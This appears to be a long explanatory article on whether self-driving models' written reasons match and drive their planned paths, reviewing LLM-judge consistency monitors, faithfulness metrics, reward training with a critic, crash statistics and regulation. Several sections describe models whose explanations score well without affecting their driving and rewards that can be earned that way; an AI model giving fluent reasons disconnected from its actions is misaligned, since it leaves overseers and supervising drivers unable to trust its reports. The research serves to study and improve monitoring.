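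The text was most reliable when the car did something routine and least reliable when the model had to work out which lane led where or whether a gap was free. The researchers chose scenes for variety, so the overall rate of 33.3% doesn't apply to ordinary driving, which has far more lane keeping.

The labels also depend mostly on one person. A second annotator independently labelled only ten of the 150 pairs and agreed with the first on the usability of nine. The two agreed on only 13 of 19 further pairs from hazardous scenes.

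### Comparing a sentence with coordinates

The researchers judged that the trajectory did not perform the stated manoeuvre for 26 of the 100 usable texts. A trajectory failed if, for example, it stayed in its lane when the stated manoeuvre was a lane change, or only slowed down when it was a full stop.

A person can check whether the trajectory matches the text by drawing the trajectory on a map. Comparing them automatically during the drive is harder, because the text describes movement relative to lanes and other vehicles, while the trajectory is a list of positions relative to the car's current position and heading.

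In one scene, the model's written reason for nudging left was that a rubbish bin was sticking out into the car's lane. The car did move 1.5 metres left within the lane, from 0.96 metres right of the centre to 0.54 metres left of it. Because the road bent right, the trajectory still ended 6.58 metres to the right of the car's original heading. Measured against that heading, even a car that kept its lane on this bend would seem to be changing lanes to the right. This is also why the KAIST comparison of left and right endpoints was a poor test for Alpamayo.

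The Virginia researchers built three monitors. The simplest matches phrases in the text with manoeuvres that it calculates from speed and curvature. The second gives the text and the raw coordinates to a judge, usually a language model, which scores their agreement from 1 to 5. A score of 1 or 2 raises an alarm. The third, the lane-aware monitor, also gives the judge the car's distance from the centre of its lane at each point. To get these distances, it lists the routes that a detailed map allows from the car's position and picks the one closest to the trajectory.

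The researchers compared the monitors by F1 score, which combines hits (mismatches that the monitor catches), misses and false alarms:

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + misses + false alarms).

F1 ranges from 0 for a monitor with no hits to 1 for a perfect monitor. With Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge, the lane-aware monitor had 21 hits, five misses and four false alarms, so its F1 was 42/51, or 0.82.

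| Evidence for the monitor | Judge | Hits (of 26) | Misses | False alarms (of 74) | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phrases and calculated manoeuvres | None | 9 | 17 | 13 | 0.38 |
| Text and coordinates | Qwen3.5-4B | 22 | 4 | 28 | 0.58 |
| Text and coordinates | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19 | 7 | 16 | 0.62 |
| Text and coordinates | Claude Opus 5.5 | 18 | 8 | 15 | 0.61 |
| Text and coordinates | Jev 1.14 | 21 | 5 | 28 | 0.56 |
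| Text, coordinates and lane | Qwen3.5-4B | 23 | 3 | 16 | 0.71 |
| Text, coordinates and lane | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 21 | 5 | 7 | 0.78 |
| Text, coordinates and lane | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21 | 5 | 4 | 0.82 |
| Text, coordinates and lane | Jev 1.14 | 23 | 3 | 22 | 0.65 |

The lane information helped every judge, mainly by removing false alarms. It did so on 21 different pairs, and in 16 of them the two ways of measuring sideways movement differed by at least a metre. Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, did better with lane information than Opus 5.5 did without it. The researchers also adapted the judge's instructions and examples to the new evidence, so part of the gain may come from those changes.

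The phrase-matching monitor is a reconstruction of the check that NVIDIA used as a training reward. It missed 17 of the 26 mismatches, so rules like these can give a high agreement score even when there are many mismatches. The comparison may understate how well such rules detect mismatches, though. If Alpamayo 1.5's training rewarded it for passing a similar check, the mismatches that remain will tend to be the ones the rules can't detect.

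Some errors remained even with lane information. Qwen rejected a text about stopping because the car was still moving forward at a few centimetres per second. It also flagged "keep distance to the lead vehicle" because the car sped up slightly, although the annotators considered the text consistent with the car's motion. None of the monitors received the position of the vehicle ahead, so they could not check whether the gap was shrinking.

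### Mismatches and unsafe driving

The annotators also marked each trajectory as safe or unsafe. Seven of the 26 trajectories that didn't match their text were unsafe (27%), compared with two of the 74 that did match (3%). If the nine unsafe trajectories had been scattered at random among the 100 pairs, seven or more would have been mismatches only about once in a thousand times, so the link is unlikely to be luck. Its size is uncertain, because with only 26 mismatches, the true share that are unsafe in similar scenes could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 46%. The same person also gave most pairs both labels, so a trajectory that looked dangerous may have been more likely to be labeled "inconsistent".

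With Opus 5.5 as the judge, most of the lane-aware monitor's alarms were false. It caught seven of the nine unsafe trajectories but also flagged 18 safe ones. A simple monitor that ignores the text and checks for other road users within two seconds' travel caught four of the nine, with 33 false alarms. The researchers include it only as a reference point, and a better monitor that ignores the text might catch more.

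Both missed trajectories matched their text, so even a perfect consistency monitor would not have flagged them. Eight more unsafe trajectories were among the 50 pairs that the researchers had already set aside by hand because the text was unusable. This method therefore can't reliably detect ten of the 17 unsafe trajectories in the collection. A check that doesn't use the text, such as RSS, would have to catch them.

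To test the monitors on more dangerous driving, the researchers ran Alpamayo 1.5 in 117 hazardous or unusual scenes and found 15 more unsafe trajectories with usable text. Ten of the 15 didn't match their text, a similar share to the earlier test. The judges flagged between six and nine of those ten, but the lane information gave no clear advantage this time.

Speed is another obstacle, because Alpamayo replans every tenth of a second, while DeepSeek took a median of 3.75 seconds to judge one lane-aware pair and Qwen took 30.5. Jev, which returns a probability for each score instead of writing text, took about 0.1 seconds but raised the most false alarms of the lane-aware judges. With Qwen as the judge, waiting for two alarms in a row raised the share of correct alarms from 58% to 88% but lowered the share of mismatches caught from 88% to 60%. The researchers worked from recorded pairs, so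 nobody yet knows whether a car that acted on the alarms would drive more safely.

### Counting what the text leaves out

Mayumu, Deng and Mukala (2026), in *Is VLA Reasoning Faithful?*, report worse figures for Alpamayo 1, the release trained without reinforcement learning. They ran it three times on each of 100 recorded clips and searched its text for keywords. Their headline figure, a "fidelity" of 42.5%, is the average of the scores for objects (35.3%) and actions (49.6%).

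The score for objects is

objects both named and present / objects named or relevant.

Suppose the car slows for a vehicle ahead, with another car in the next lane and a person on the pavement. The explanation "Slow down for the lead vehicle" names only one of the three relevant objects, so it scores 1/3, even though it may be exactly right. NVIDIA trained the model to write explanations like this, since the labels described in *Alpamayo-R1* include only the causes that motivate the decision.

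The 94 pedestrians reported as missed have the same problem. Pedestrians counted if they were within 30 metres ahead of or behind the car and within 15 metres to either side, even if the car had already passed them. Their absence from the text doesn't show that the network failed to detect them or that they mattered to the driving. Nguyen and colleagues found that Alpamayo 1.5 mentioned a stopped car outside its path in 99% of texts when the stopped car was more than 20 metres away, but in only 72% when it was 10 to 20 metres away. By then the stopped car had moved to the edge of the view, so it was reasonable to leave it out.

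Keyword matching can also make the text look better than it is. Mayumu and colleagues found invented objects in 8.9% of runs, whereas the Virginia annotators found false or unsupported claims in 29% of texts. The two studies used different models and scenes, but their methods can also detect different errors. A keyword search can accept "lead vehicle" if any vehicle is ahead, even one in another lane.

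Mayumu and colleagues counted a car as stopped only if its speed was below 0.5 metres per second at the end of the trajectory. By that measure, the car did not stop in 37.9% of the runs where the text called for a stop. But a car that brakes steadily from 15 metres per second at 2 metres per second squared needs 7.5 seconds to stop, and Alpamayo's trajectories last 6.4 seconds, so this car would fail the test while doing what the text stated. Some of the failures are probably real, but the Virginia figure of 26 mismatches in 100 is better evidence because people judged each case. Mayumu and colleagues also found that runs with a fidelity below one half had 34.5% more displacement error, so even a crude score may give some warning of bad planning.

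### Text and path that change together

Mayumu and colleagues also blurred the front camera images and covered a tenth of the picture. Both the text and the path changed in 221 of 265 runs (83.4%), which the researchers labelled "faithful". In 38 runs (14.3%), the path changed but the text stayed the same. They call this a silent failure because someone monitoring only the text would miss the change.

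Silent failures, where the path changes but the text doesn't, are informative because a change in the text can't have caused the change in the path. But it is a mistake to label cases where both change "faithful". Suppose fog hides the car ahead. The text may change from "keep distance to the lead vehicle" to "keep lane since the road is clear", and the path may speed up. This would happen if the path depended on the text, but also if the text and the path each depended on the images and had no effect on each other.

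Chance may also explain some of the changes. When Mayumu and colleagues changed only the random seed, the model produced different texts for 88 of the 100 clips. Unless the seed stayed fixed when they blurred the images, many texts would have changed even without the blurring.

Their formal definition of faithfulness has a related flaw. It requires that

I(text; path | scene) ≈ 0,

meaning that once the scene is known, the text gives no further information about the path. Consider a model that can pass an obstacle on either side. It writes "left" or "right" at random and then steers that way. The text completely determines the side, so it gives one bit of information and the model fails the definition. A model whose text has no connection at all with its choice of side gives zero bits and passes.

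Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026), in *Lost in Fog*, ran a much larger test of this kind at NVIDIA. They altered each of 1,996 clips in eight ways, by adding noise or fog or changing the brightness, and compared Alpamayo 1's output for the altered and clean images. They kept the random seed fixed, so chance did not contribute to the differences. The text changed in 5,443 of the 15,968 comparisons. The path shifted by an average of 21.8 metres when the text changed and 4.1 metres when it didn't.

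These distances are larger than the typical shift in the path because they combine the shifts at all 64 of its points. The measure is the square root of the sum of the squared shifts, so a path that shifts by one metre at every point scores √64, or 8 metres. A score of 21.8 metres therefore corresponds to a typical shift of about 2.7 metres, and 4.1 metres to about half a metre. The paper treats any score above 5 metres as unsafe, though a path can exceed that by shifting little more than 0.6 metres at each point.

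The association is still strong, so the text could be useful as a warning. A change in the text caught 65% of the shifts above 5 metres, with a false alarm in 10% of the other cases. This warning worked less well in heavy noise, when the path often went wrong while the explanations stayed fluent. A car on the road can't compare a foggy image with a clean copy, so Priyadershi and Frtunikj suggest watching for sudden changes in the text from one moment to the next.

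The paper calls the link between the text and the path "correlational rather than causal", because both may depend on the same internal information. Darkening the images changed 39% of the texts but increased the average displacement error by only 0.05 metres, which shows how loosely text and path can be connected.

Priyadershi and Frtunikj also tested the text's influence more directly by limiting Alpamayo 1 to a single token of text. The displacement error, averaged over the clean and altered images, rose from 2.06 to 2.33 metres. This suggests writing a full explanation helps the model plan, which fits the KAIST finding that deleting its text changed its path. But the model had learned to plan with a full explanation, so some of the extra error may come from the unfamiliar format. The test also can't show whether the meaning of the explanation matters.

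### Training a model to be consistent

Reinforcement learning can improve a model's driving without improving the reasons it writes. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) compared versions of Alpamayo before and after this training on 200 recorded scenes. An annotator judged whether the two versions' reasons differed in substance and whether each was true of the scene. The researchers then checked which version's path was closer to the recorded one.

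The sideways error fell most reliably in scenes where the text had improved. But it also tended to fall where the two texts were similar and neither was true of the scene, and even where the earlier text was better. The version from before the training more often had the better path only in scenes where the texts differed and neither was true. Foutter and colleagues conclude that the connection between good reasons and good paths is inconclusive. That is a fair reading, but even in a model that follows its text, the path can improve while the text stays the same. For example, "Slow down for the car ahead" doesn't specify how hard to brake, so a model can learn to brake more like the recorded driver without changing the text.

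They then trained a planner of their own to be more consistent. It writes a description of the scene, a justification and a pair of actions from a fixed list, such as "yield" and "lane keeping", and then outputs its path. This structure allows five checks:

1. Is the scene description true of the camera images?
2. Does the justification follow from the scene description?
3. Do the actions fit the justification?
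4. Does the path perform the actions?
5. Does the path fit the justification?

The last check catches a model that writes a detailed justification but then follows only the action label. The justification might mention braking to a stop while the path has the car slow only a little, which could still count as "yield".

Foutter and colleagues built a critic called Pinocchio to apply the checks during training. The model has 4 billion weights and estimates the probability of passing each check. It learned from 40,000 examples labelled by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers had deliberately made some of these inconsistent, for example by swapping in the justification from another scene. Four people also labelled 100 of the examples. Excluding ties, Gemini agreed with the majority in 87 to 95% of cases, depending on the check.

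The human raters agreed least about whether a scene description matched the images. Their average Cohen's kappa on this question was 0.48, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The Virginia figure for false claims depends on a similar judgement, made mostly by one annotator.

Apart from a term for correct formatting, the training reward is

−(displacement error in metres) + ln p₁ + ln p₂ + ln p₃ + ln p₄ + ln p₅,

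where each p is Pinocchio's probability for one check. If all five are 0.95, the logarithms add up to −0.26. If one of them drops to 0.05, the sum falls to −3.20. A single clear inconsistency thus costs about as much as 2.9 extra metres of displacement error.

This table gives the share of outputs that passed each check on about 20,000 scenes from Germany, after training on scenes from the United States. The "general judge" is a general-purpose model the same size as Pinocchio, with no extra training for this task. It compares the planner's output with the labelled answer, much as NVIDIA's grading model did.

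| Check | Before reinforcement learning | Reward for path accuracy only | Reward from general judge | Reward from Pinocchio and path accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scene description | 48.0% | 51.7% | 76.9% | 69.2% |
| Justification | 68.5% | 72.7% | 89.9% | 86.4% |
| Actions | 95.1% | 95.5% | 97.4% | 97.3% |
| Path and actions | 60.1% | 73.6% | 78.3% | 82.5% |
| Path and justification | 43.2% | 59.1% | 64.8% | 71.1% |
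| All five | 27.7% | 43.4% | 57.5% | 61.4% |
| Displacement error | 6.12 m | 4.17 m | 4.28 m | 4.32 m |

The paper's summary gives Pinocchio's gains in faithfulness as 4% over the general judge and 18% over path accuracy alone. Both are percentage-point differences from Pinocchio's result of 61.4%. Pinocchio did best on the two checks involving the path, while the general judge did better on the scene description and the justification. Even with Pinocchio, almost four in ten outputs failed at least one check. Gemini also graded these results, and Pinocchio was trained on Gemini's answers, so part of its small lead over the general judge could come from learning what Gemini accepts.

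Foutter and colleagues expected consistent reasoning to help most in rare situations. They added a hazard, such as a fire or a fallen cyclist, to the camera images of 66 scenes and used Gemini to judge whether the text and the path responded to it. Their planner gave a fully consistent response in 7.6% of scenes, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo 1.5. That is about five scenes against three, too few to show that the training helped, though the paper describes it as a 1.6-fold improvement.

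When the path and text were scored separately, their planner's path responded properly to the hazard in 21 scenes, but its text did so in only 12. So in at least nine scenes, the path responded properly and the text did not.

### A model that passes every check

Foutter and colleagues explain why passing the checks does not make a model faithful. They start with a strict definition, in which every stage of the output depends only on the stage before it:

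p(scene, justification, actions, path | images) = p(scene | images) × p(justification | scene) × p(actions | justification) × p(path | actions).

In a model where the images can influence the path only through the action, changing the action from "lane keeping" to "turn right" must produce a path that turns right.

They prove that a faithful model must pass all five checks every time. Each stage can get its content only from the previous one, so a perfect judge would find every neighbouring pair consistent. The justification can affect the path only through the actions, so the justification and the path must also be consistent. A model that fails any check therefore can't be faithful in this sense.

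The proof depends on the unstated assumption that each stage uses the previous one according to its ordinary meaning. A model that accelerated whenever it wrote "stop" would depend entirely on its text and still fail the checks. ORION shows that networks can use text in strange ways, since its path responds to a repeated word with no relevant meaning.

The strict definition also rules out any practical planner. "Lane keeping" contains no information about where the road bends, so a planner given only that action could not steer around a curve. A practical planner has to get the shape of the road from the images, so the images can influence the path without going through the text.

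This is why the proof doesn't work in reverse. Imagine two simple models that drive towards a crossing. The first writes a sentence about the crossing and then stops only if the sentence contains an instruction to stop. The second works out its path from the images alone, writes a sentence that accurately describes the scene and the path, and then outputs the path.

| Images | Text | Path of the model that uses its text | Path of the model that ignores its text |
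| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pedestrian on the crossing | Its own: "stop for the pedestrian" | Stops | Stops |
| Empty crossing | Its own: "keep speed, the crossing is clear" | Keeps speed | Keeps speed |
| Pedestrian on the crossing | Replaced: "keep speed, the crossing is clear" | Keeps speed | Stops |

Both models pass every check when they write their own text. Their texts and paths are identical in every scene, so a monitor or critic that examines only the images, text and path can't tell them apart, however accurate it is. Replacing the text reveals the difference immediately.

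Pinocchio's reward therefore has the same weakness as NVIDIA's reward for agreement: a planner can earn it by describing its path more accurately, even if its written reasons don't affect the path. Foutter and colleagues also tried a reward that comes closer to measuring influence. It compared the probability of the planner's path after its own text with the probability after text for a different manoeuvre, and was higher when the difference was larger. Only 43.9% of outputs from the planner trained with this reward passed all five checks, about the same as with the reward for path accuracy alone. They did not replace the text in the trained planners and measure how the paths changed, so their results don't show whether either reward made the path depend more on the written reason.

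## Does a good driving record make reasons unnecessary?

If the reasons a model gives can score well without affecting its driving, a developer might ignore them and count crashes instead. On this view, a robotaxi's value depends on how often it crashes compared with human drivers, however convincing its explanations are. If it crashes a third as often, it is worth having even if nobody can explain its decisions.

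Jonathan Adkins, head of the Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA), which represents US state road-safety offices, takes roughly this position. Smart Cities Dive quotes him as wanting people to judge the technology by "consistent data collected over millions of miles" rather than by a viral video or an isolated incident. In GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, he complains that people expect driverless cars to be flawless while quietly accepting human drivers' record.

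### People misreport their reasons too

Human drivers don't have to explain their decisions accurately to get a licence, and they often couldn't. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers were asked to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. Shoppers chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, but nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked directly.

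Nisbett and Wilson argued that people who explain their own choices often infer a plausible cause, much as an observer would. They are right when the plausible cause happens to be the real one. A driving model that plans from its images and then writes a sensible explanation is in a similar position.

Crash investigators don't rely on what drivers tell them. In June 2026, a Tesla hit a house near Houston and killed a woman inside. The driver told authorities that he was using automation, and Tesla's AI chief disputed this, according to Bloomberg News' *NTSB Opens Probe Into Fatal Tesla Crash in Texas*. Engadget's *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* reports that the NTSB preliminarily found he had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator all the way down. His statement may have been true of the moments before he pressed the pedal,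 but it would have misled anyone who took it as an explanation of the crash.

### How often driverless cars crash

Waymo is the only company that publishes enough mileage data for a proper comparison with human drivers. The main independent comparison comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers. Its preprint *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in four urban areas from 2021 to 2024, excluding freeways.

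The researchers first had to make the crash counts comparable. During those years, companies had to report almost any contact to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, while people often don't report a scraped bumper to anyone. They read the reports on 736 crashes of automated cars from all companies and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159, of which 64 involved Waymo cars without a human driver.

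The table also includes results from *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, a peer-reviewed study by Waymo researchers (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), and the latest figures from Waymo's *Safety Impact*. Rates are per million miles.

| Source | Driverless miles | Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
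| Teoh and colleagues | About 50 million | Worth reporting to police | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% (60–75%) |
| Kusano and colleagues | 56.7 million | Injury, between vehicles at a junction | Not given | Not given | 96% (87–99%) |
| Waymo, to June 2026 | 271.3 million | Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% (79–85%) |
| Waymo, to June 2026 | 271.3 million | Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% (85–99%) |

The intervals in the last two rows are calculated from Waymo's published differences. Those differences imply that Waymo's cars had about 183 injury crashes where human drivers would have had 1,024, and three serious ones where human drivers would have had 58. The calculation treats the human rate as exact, so the true uncertainty is somewhat larger.

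Some results for particular crash types and cities are much weaker than the totals. Teoh and colleagues report that other vehicles rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often, but the interval runs from 65% less often to 3% more often. The cyclist crash rate was 19% higher than for human drivers, but this is based on only three crashes, so it isn't evidence that the cars are worse around cyclists. The overall reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests this difference may reflect inconsistencies in which crashes count as reportable.

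Empty cars account for part of the reduction in injuries. Almost half of the 64 Waymo cars had nobody inside, so fewer people could be hurt. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), a preprint covering all US operators, found an injury in 28% of the driverless crashes compared and 66% of the human ones. Counting only occupied driverless cars raised the first figure to 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that its airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes in which an airbag went off are also down by 82%. This is a good reply because empty seats don't affect that measure.

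Waymo also raises the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people don't report. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.56 per million miles and the reduction about 74%. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a comparison that uses insurance claims instead of police reports. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers, and 86% and 90% fewer than people driving recent-model cars.

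The human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, and Streetsblog USA considers it far too low a standard. Teoh and colleagues agree that beating the average doesn't make a fleet "safe". A comparison with sober, attentive drivers would be more demanding, but nobody records how many miles such drivers cover. The head of the IIHS is also cautious, calling Waymo's cars safer than human drivers "on a limited scale" in IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

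Even so, several methods with different weaknesses agree that Waymo's fleet has far fewer injury crashes on the streets where it operates, which makes the evidence strong. That evidence doesn't apply to other companies' software. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a test track. It crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times the average human rate, and had only six of the 14 driving skills they tested.

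### 275 million miles without a death

Deaths are so rare that a fleet needs an enormous mileage to show anything about them. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, a study from the research organisation RAND, calculated how many miles driverless cars would need. They used the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, which is a probability of

p = 1.09 / 100,000,000 = 0.0000000109

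for each mile. As with the 300 pedestrian scenes, a fleet shows with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher once (1 − p)ⁿ, the chance of driving n miles without a death at that rate, falls to 5%:

n = ln(20) / p = 2.996 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles.

According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12 and a half years of test driving.

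A single death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 578 million. Even then, the record would show only that the fleet is no worse than human drivers. If the fleet's death rate is close to the human one, measuring it to within 20% would require data on around 96 deaths, which would take about 8.8 billion miles of driving.

Waymo's 271.3 million miles are close to the first threshold, but that threshold applies only to a fleet that has had no deaths. Waymo doesn't publish a separate rate for fatal crashes because it considers its mileage too low for a reliable comparison.

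Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in Waymo's first 50 million driverless miles, but that is too few miles to show that its cars have a lower fatal crash rate than human drivers. On the same kinds of roads, 4,895 human-driven vehicles were in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or about 1.1 for every 50 million miles. A fleet with the same rate would have a one-in-three chance of driving 50 million miles without a fatal crash.

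### What a software update does to the record

A crash record describes the software that drove the miles, and companies keep replacing that software. If a fleet drives 275 million miles without a death using ten releases, each driving 27.5 million miles in turn, the total supports the claim about human-level safety only if the releases are about equally safe. The newest release's own miles are only enough to show that its rate is below 10.9 deaths per 100 million miles, which is ten times the human rate.

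Injury crashes would reveal a problem sooner. Waymo's cars drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, or nearly 4 million a week. If an update to the whole fleet doubled the rate of injury crashes from 0.67 to 1.34 per million miles, the first week would bring about five on average instead of about three. The old software would have had five or more in about one week out of seven, so nobody could be sure there was a problem. After a month there would be about 23 instead of 11, which chance could hardly explain. But by then the update would have caused about a dozen extra injury crashes.

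For deaths, Waymo would have to leave its software unchanged for about 16 months to reach 275 million miles at this pace.

Waymo combines data from all its software releases in its crash results and points out that researchers do the same for other safety technology, such as automatic emergency braking. It approves each release for the road using separate tests, and describes the crash record as a check on that process afterwards. So Waymo, whose fleet provides the best evidence for the fourth view, relies on other evidence whenever it changes its software.

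### Why a low rate doesn't explain a crash

A low crash rate can hide a fault that engineers would want to fix. Suppose an unusual lane marking makes a driverless car swerve, and this injures someone once every 10 million miles. At 4 million miles a week, the fleet would have such a crash every two and a half weeks. The fault would raise an injury rate of 0.67 per million miles to 0.77, still about 80% below the human rate. Because every car in the fleet has the same software, they will all repeat the error until engineers find it, whereas one person's misreading of a lane marking doesn't spread to other drivers.

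The crash rate also doesn't determine who should pay for a particular crash. Waymo counts every crash regardless of responsibility and notes that fault is a legal question. Someone injured by a robotaxi needs to know whether the car did something wrong in that crash, and the hundreds of crashes the fleet avoided elsewhere don't show that.

Even crash statistics depend on explanations, because researchers have to rely on the companies' written accounts of how each crash happened. Jang used a language model to extract details from these accounts and compared the results with other fields the companies had filled in. In 26 crashes, the damaged areas indicated that the automated car had hit the other party, but the model's output matched this in only seven. Jang attributes the discrepancy to how the companies described the crashes, though the model's errors could also contribute. In 20 of the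 112 crashes in which an airbag went off, the account mentioned nothing that would have made the crash seem worth reporting to the police.

### Two crashes in hands-free Fords

Investigators can learn a lot about a single crash without a written reason from the software. In early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es hit stationary cars on highways in San Antonio and Philadelphia at more than 70 mph, killing three people. Both drivers were using BlueCruise, a hands-free system that steers and controls the speed but requires the driver to watch the road. According to the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), the cars recorded no braking or steering by the driver or the system before impact.

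The investigators had several kinds of evidence:

- **San Antonio:** the direction of the driver's gaze in the last five seconds, and data on the driving mode, speed and hands-off alerts that ended about five and a half minutes before the crash.
- **Philadelphia:** one image a second from the forward camera, starting two seconds before impact, a still from the camera that watches the driver, and values from the BlueCruise module that changed during the crash.
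- **Tests and measurements:** laser scans of the damaged vehicles, and a trial in which a person in another Mach-E held a phone upright in front of the road ahead.

The gaze data and the trial revealed two faults in Ford's driver-monitoring software. A brief glance at the road reset the timer for the distraction warning, so the San Antonio driver could keep looking back at the car's screen. The software also couldn't tell whether a driver was looking at the road or at a phone held in the same direction. The NTSB thinks the Philadelphia driver, who was also impaired and speeding, was probably using her phone.

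The NTSB's explanation for why the cars didn't brake is that their collision-avoidance systems likely couldn't handle approaching a stationary vehicle at highway speed at night. From this, we can tell whether it could happen again.

Ford was a party to the NTSB's investigation of the San Antonio crash. The NTSB criticises the system that sends data back to the company, because it doesn't transmit direct signs of a crash, such as an airbag deployment. According to WardsAuto, Ford replied that alcohol was a key factor and that it would seriously consider the NTSB's recommendations.

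In two other cases, Tesla withheld its description of the crash from the public. Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, reports that two Tesla Model 3s stopped in live freeway lanes in Florida and Arizona in October 2025. Other vehicles hit them, and both Tesla drivers died. Tesla's reports to NHTSA confirm that a driver-assistance system was on and that the cars were stationary. But Tesla redacted the crash descriptions, the software version and the conditions in which the system is meant to operate from the published reports, as confidential business information.

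The published reports don't establish why the cars stopped, or even whether the driver-assistance system stopped them. If the software had written a reason, Tesla could have tried to keep that confidential too, so a model's written reasons are of little use to the public unless somebody can make the company release them.

### What companies must record and explain

In the United States, the Standing General Order has required companies to report crashes involving driverless cars or driver-assistance systems to NHTSA since 2021. For driverless cars, it applies if the automation was on within 30 seconds of the crash. Since June 2025, minor crashes have had to meet a damage threshold to be reported, one closer to the threshold for police reports. The order doesn't require companies to report their mileage, so Teoh and colleagues could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo.

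No federal rule requires cars to record what a driver-assistance system was doing before a crash. The NTSB asked for such data in 2017, and in 2026 it closed those requests as "Unacceptable Action/Superseded". In April 2026 it made a new request that cars record at least whether the system was available and switched on, which alerts the driver got, and any system faults. This minimum doesn't include what the software detected or why it chose a path, so it would be much less informative than the Tempe log.

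The United Nations vehicle regulations, which the EU and Japan apply but the United States does not, already require cars to record some data. UN Regulation 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's constant supervision. The car must log when the system switches on or off, when it prompts the driver to take over, when it starts an emergency manoeuvre and when it detects a collision. UN Regulation 160 requires an event data recorder, which stores values such as speed and braking around a crash. An investigator could learn from these records that the car began an emergency manoeuvre three seconds before impact, but not which object it was reacting to.

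Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives people a right to an explanation of some AI-assisted decisions, but not of a car's driving decisions. People can get "clear and meaningful explanations" when an organisation uses certain high-risk AI systems to make a decision that significantly affects them. Those systems are on a list that includes software for hiring and judging creditworthiness. The list also includes AI for managing road traffic, but Article 86 excludes that category.

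Cars are outside Article 86 for another reason too. The EU regulates them through type approval, in which an authority tests and approves a model before the maker can sell it. Article 2 of the Act exempts products covered by the type-approval law from most of the Act, including Article 86. When the European Commission writes new vehicle rules, it must take into account the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which include record-keeping and transparency. That could lead to better logs, but it doesn't give an injured pedestrian the right to an explanation of why the car didn't stop.

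### Do explanations help drivers or make them too trusting?

A crash rate doesn't help someone supervising a system like BlueCruise know when it is about to fail, but explanations can. *Why did my car just do that?* (Koo, Kwac and colleagues, 2015) reports a driving-simulator experiment in which a car announced that it was about to brake automatically. Drivers who heard only what the car was doing, such as "The car is braking", drove poorly. Those who heard only the reason, such as "Obstacle ahead", drove better and liked the message more. Those who heard both drove most safely but had more negative feelings. In the studies of CW-Net, concept explanations also helped people predict what the car would do.

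The explanations in the braking experiment were true. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) tested what happens when an AI system is sometimes wrong, using text-classification tasks and law-school admission questions. Explanations made people more likely to accept the system's answer whether it was right or wrong. Driving is a different task, but a similar effect would be dangerous in any car that needs supervision. The NTSB found that the San Antonio driver already relied too much on BlueCruise, and a fluent commentary could make such a driver even less watchful.

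Wrong explanations can also make people trust a car too little. For *What Did My Car Say?* (2024), Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues showed 232 people simulated drives with accurate or faulty explanations. The driving was identical, but people who got faulty explanations rated the car's driving ability lower and felt less comfortable relying on it. They judged the driving partly by the explanations, so a car with better explanations could seem to drive better without crashing less often.
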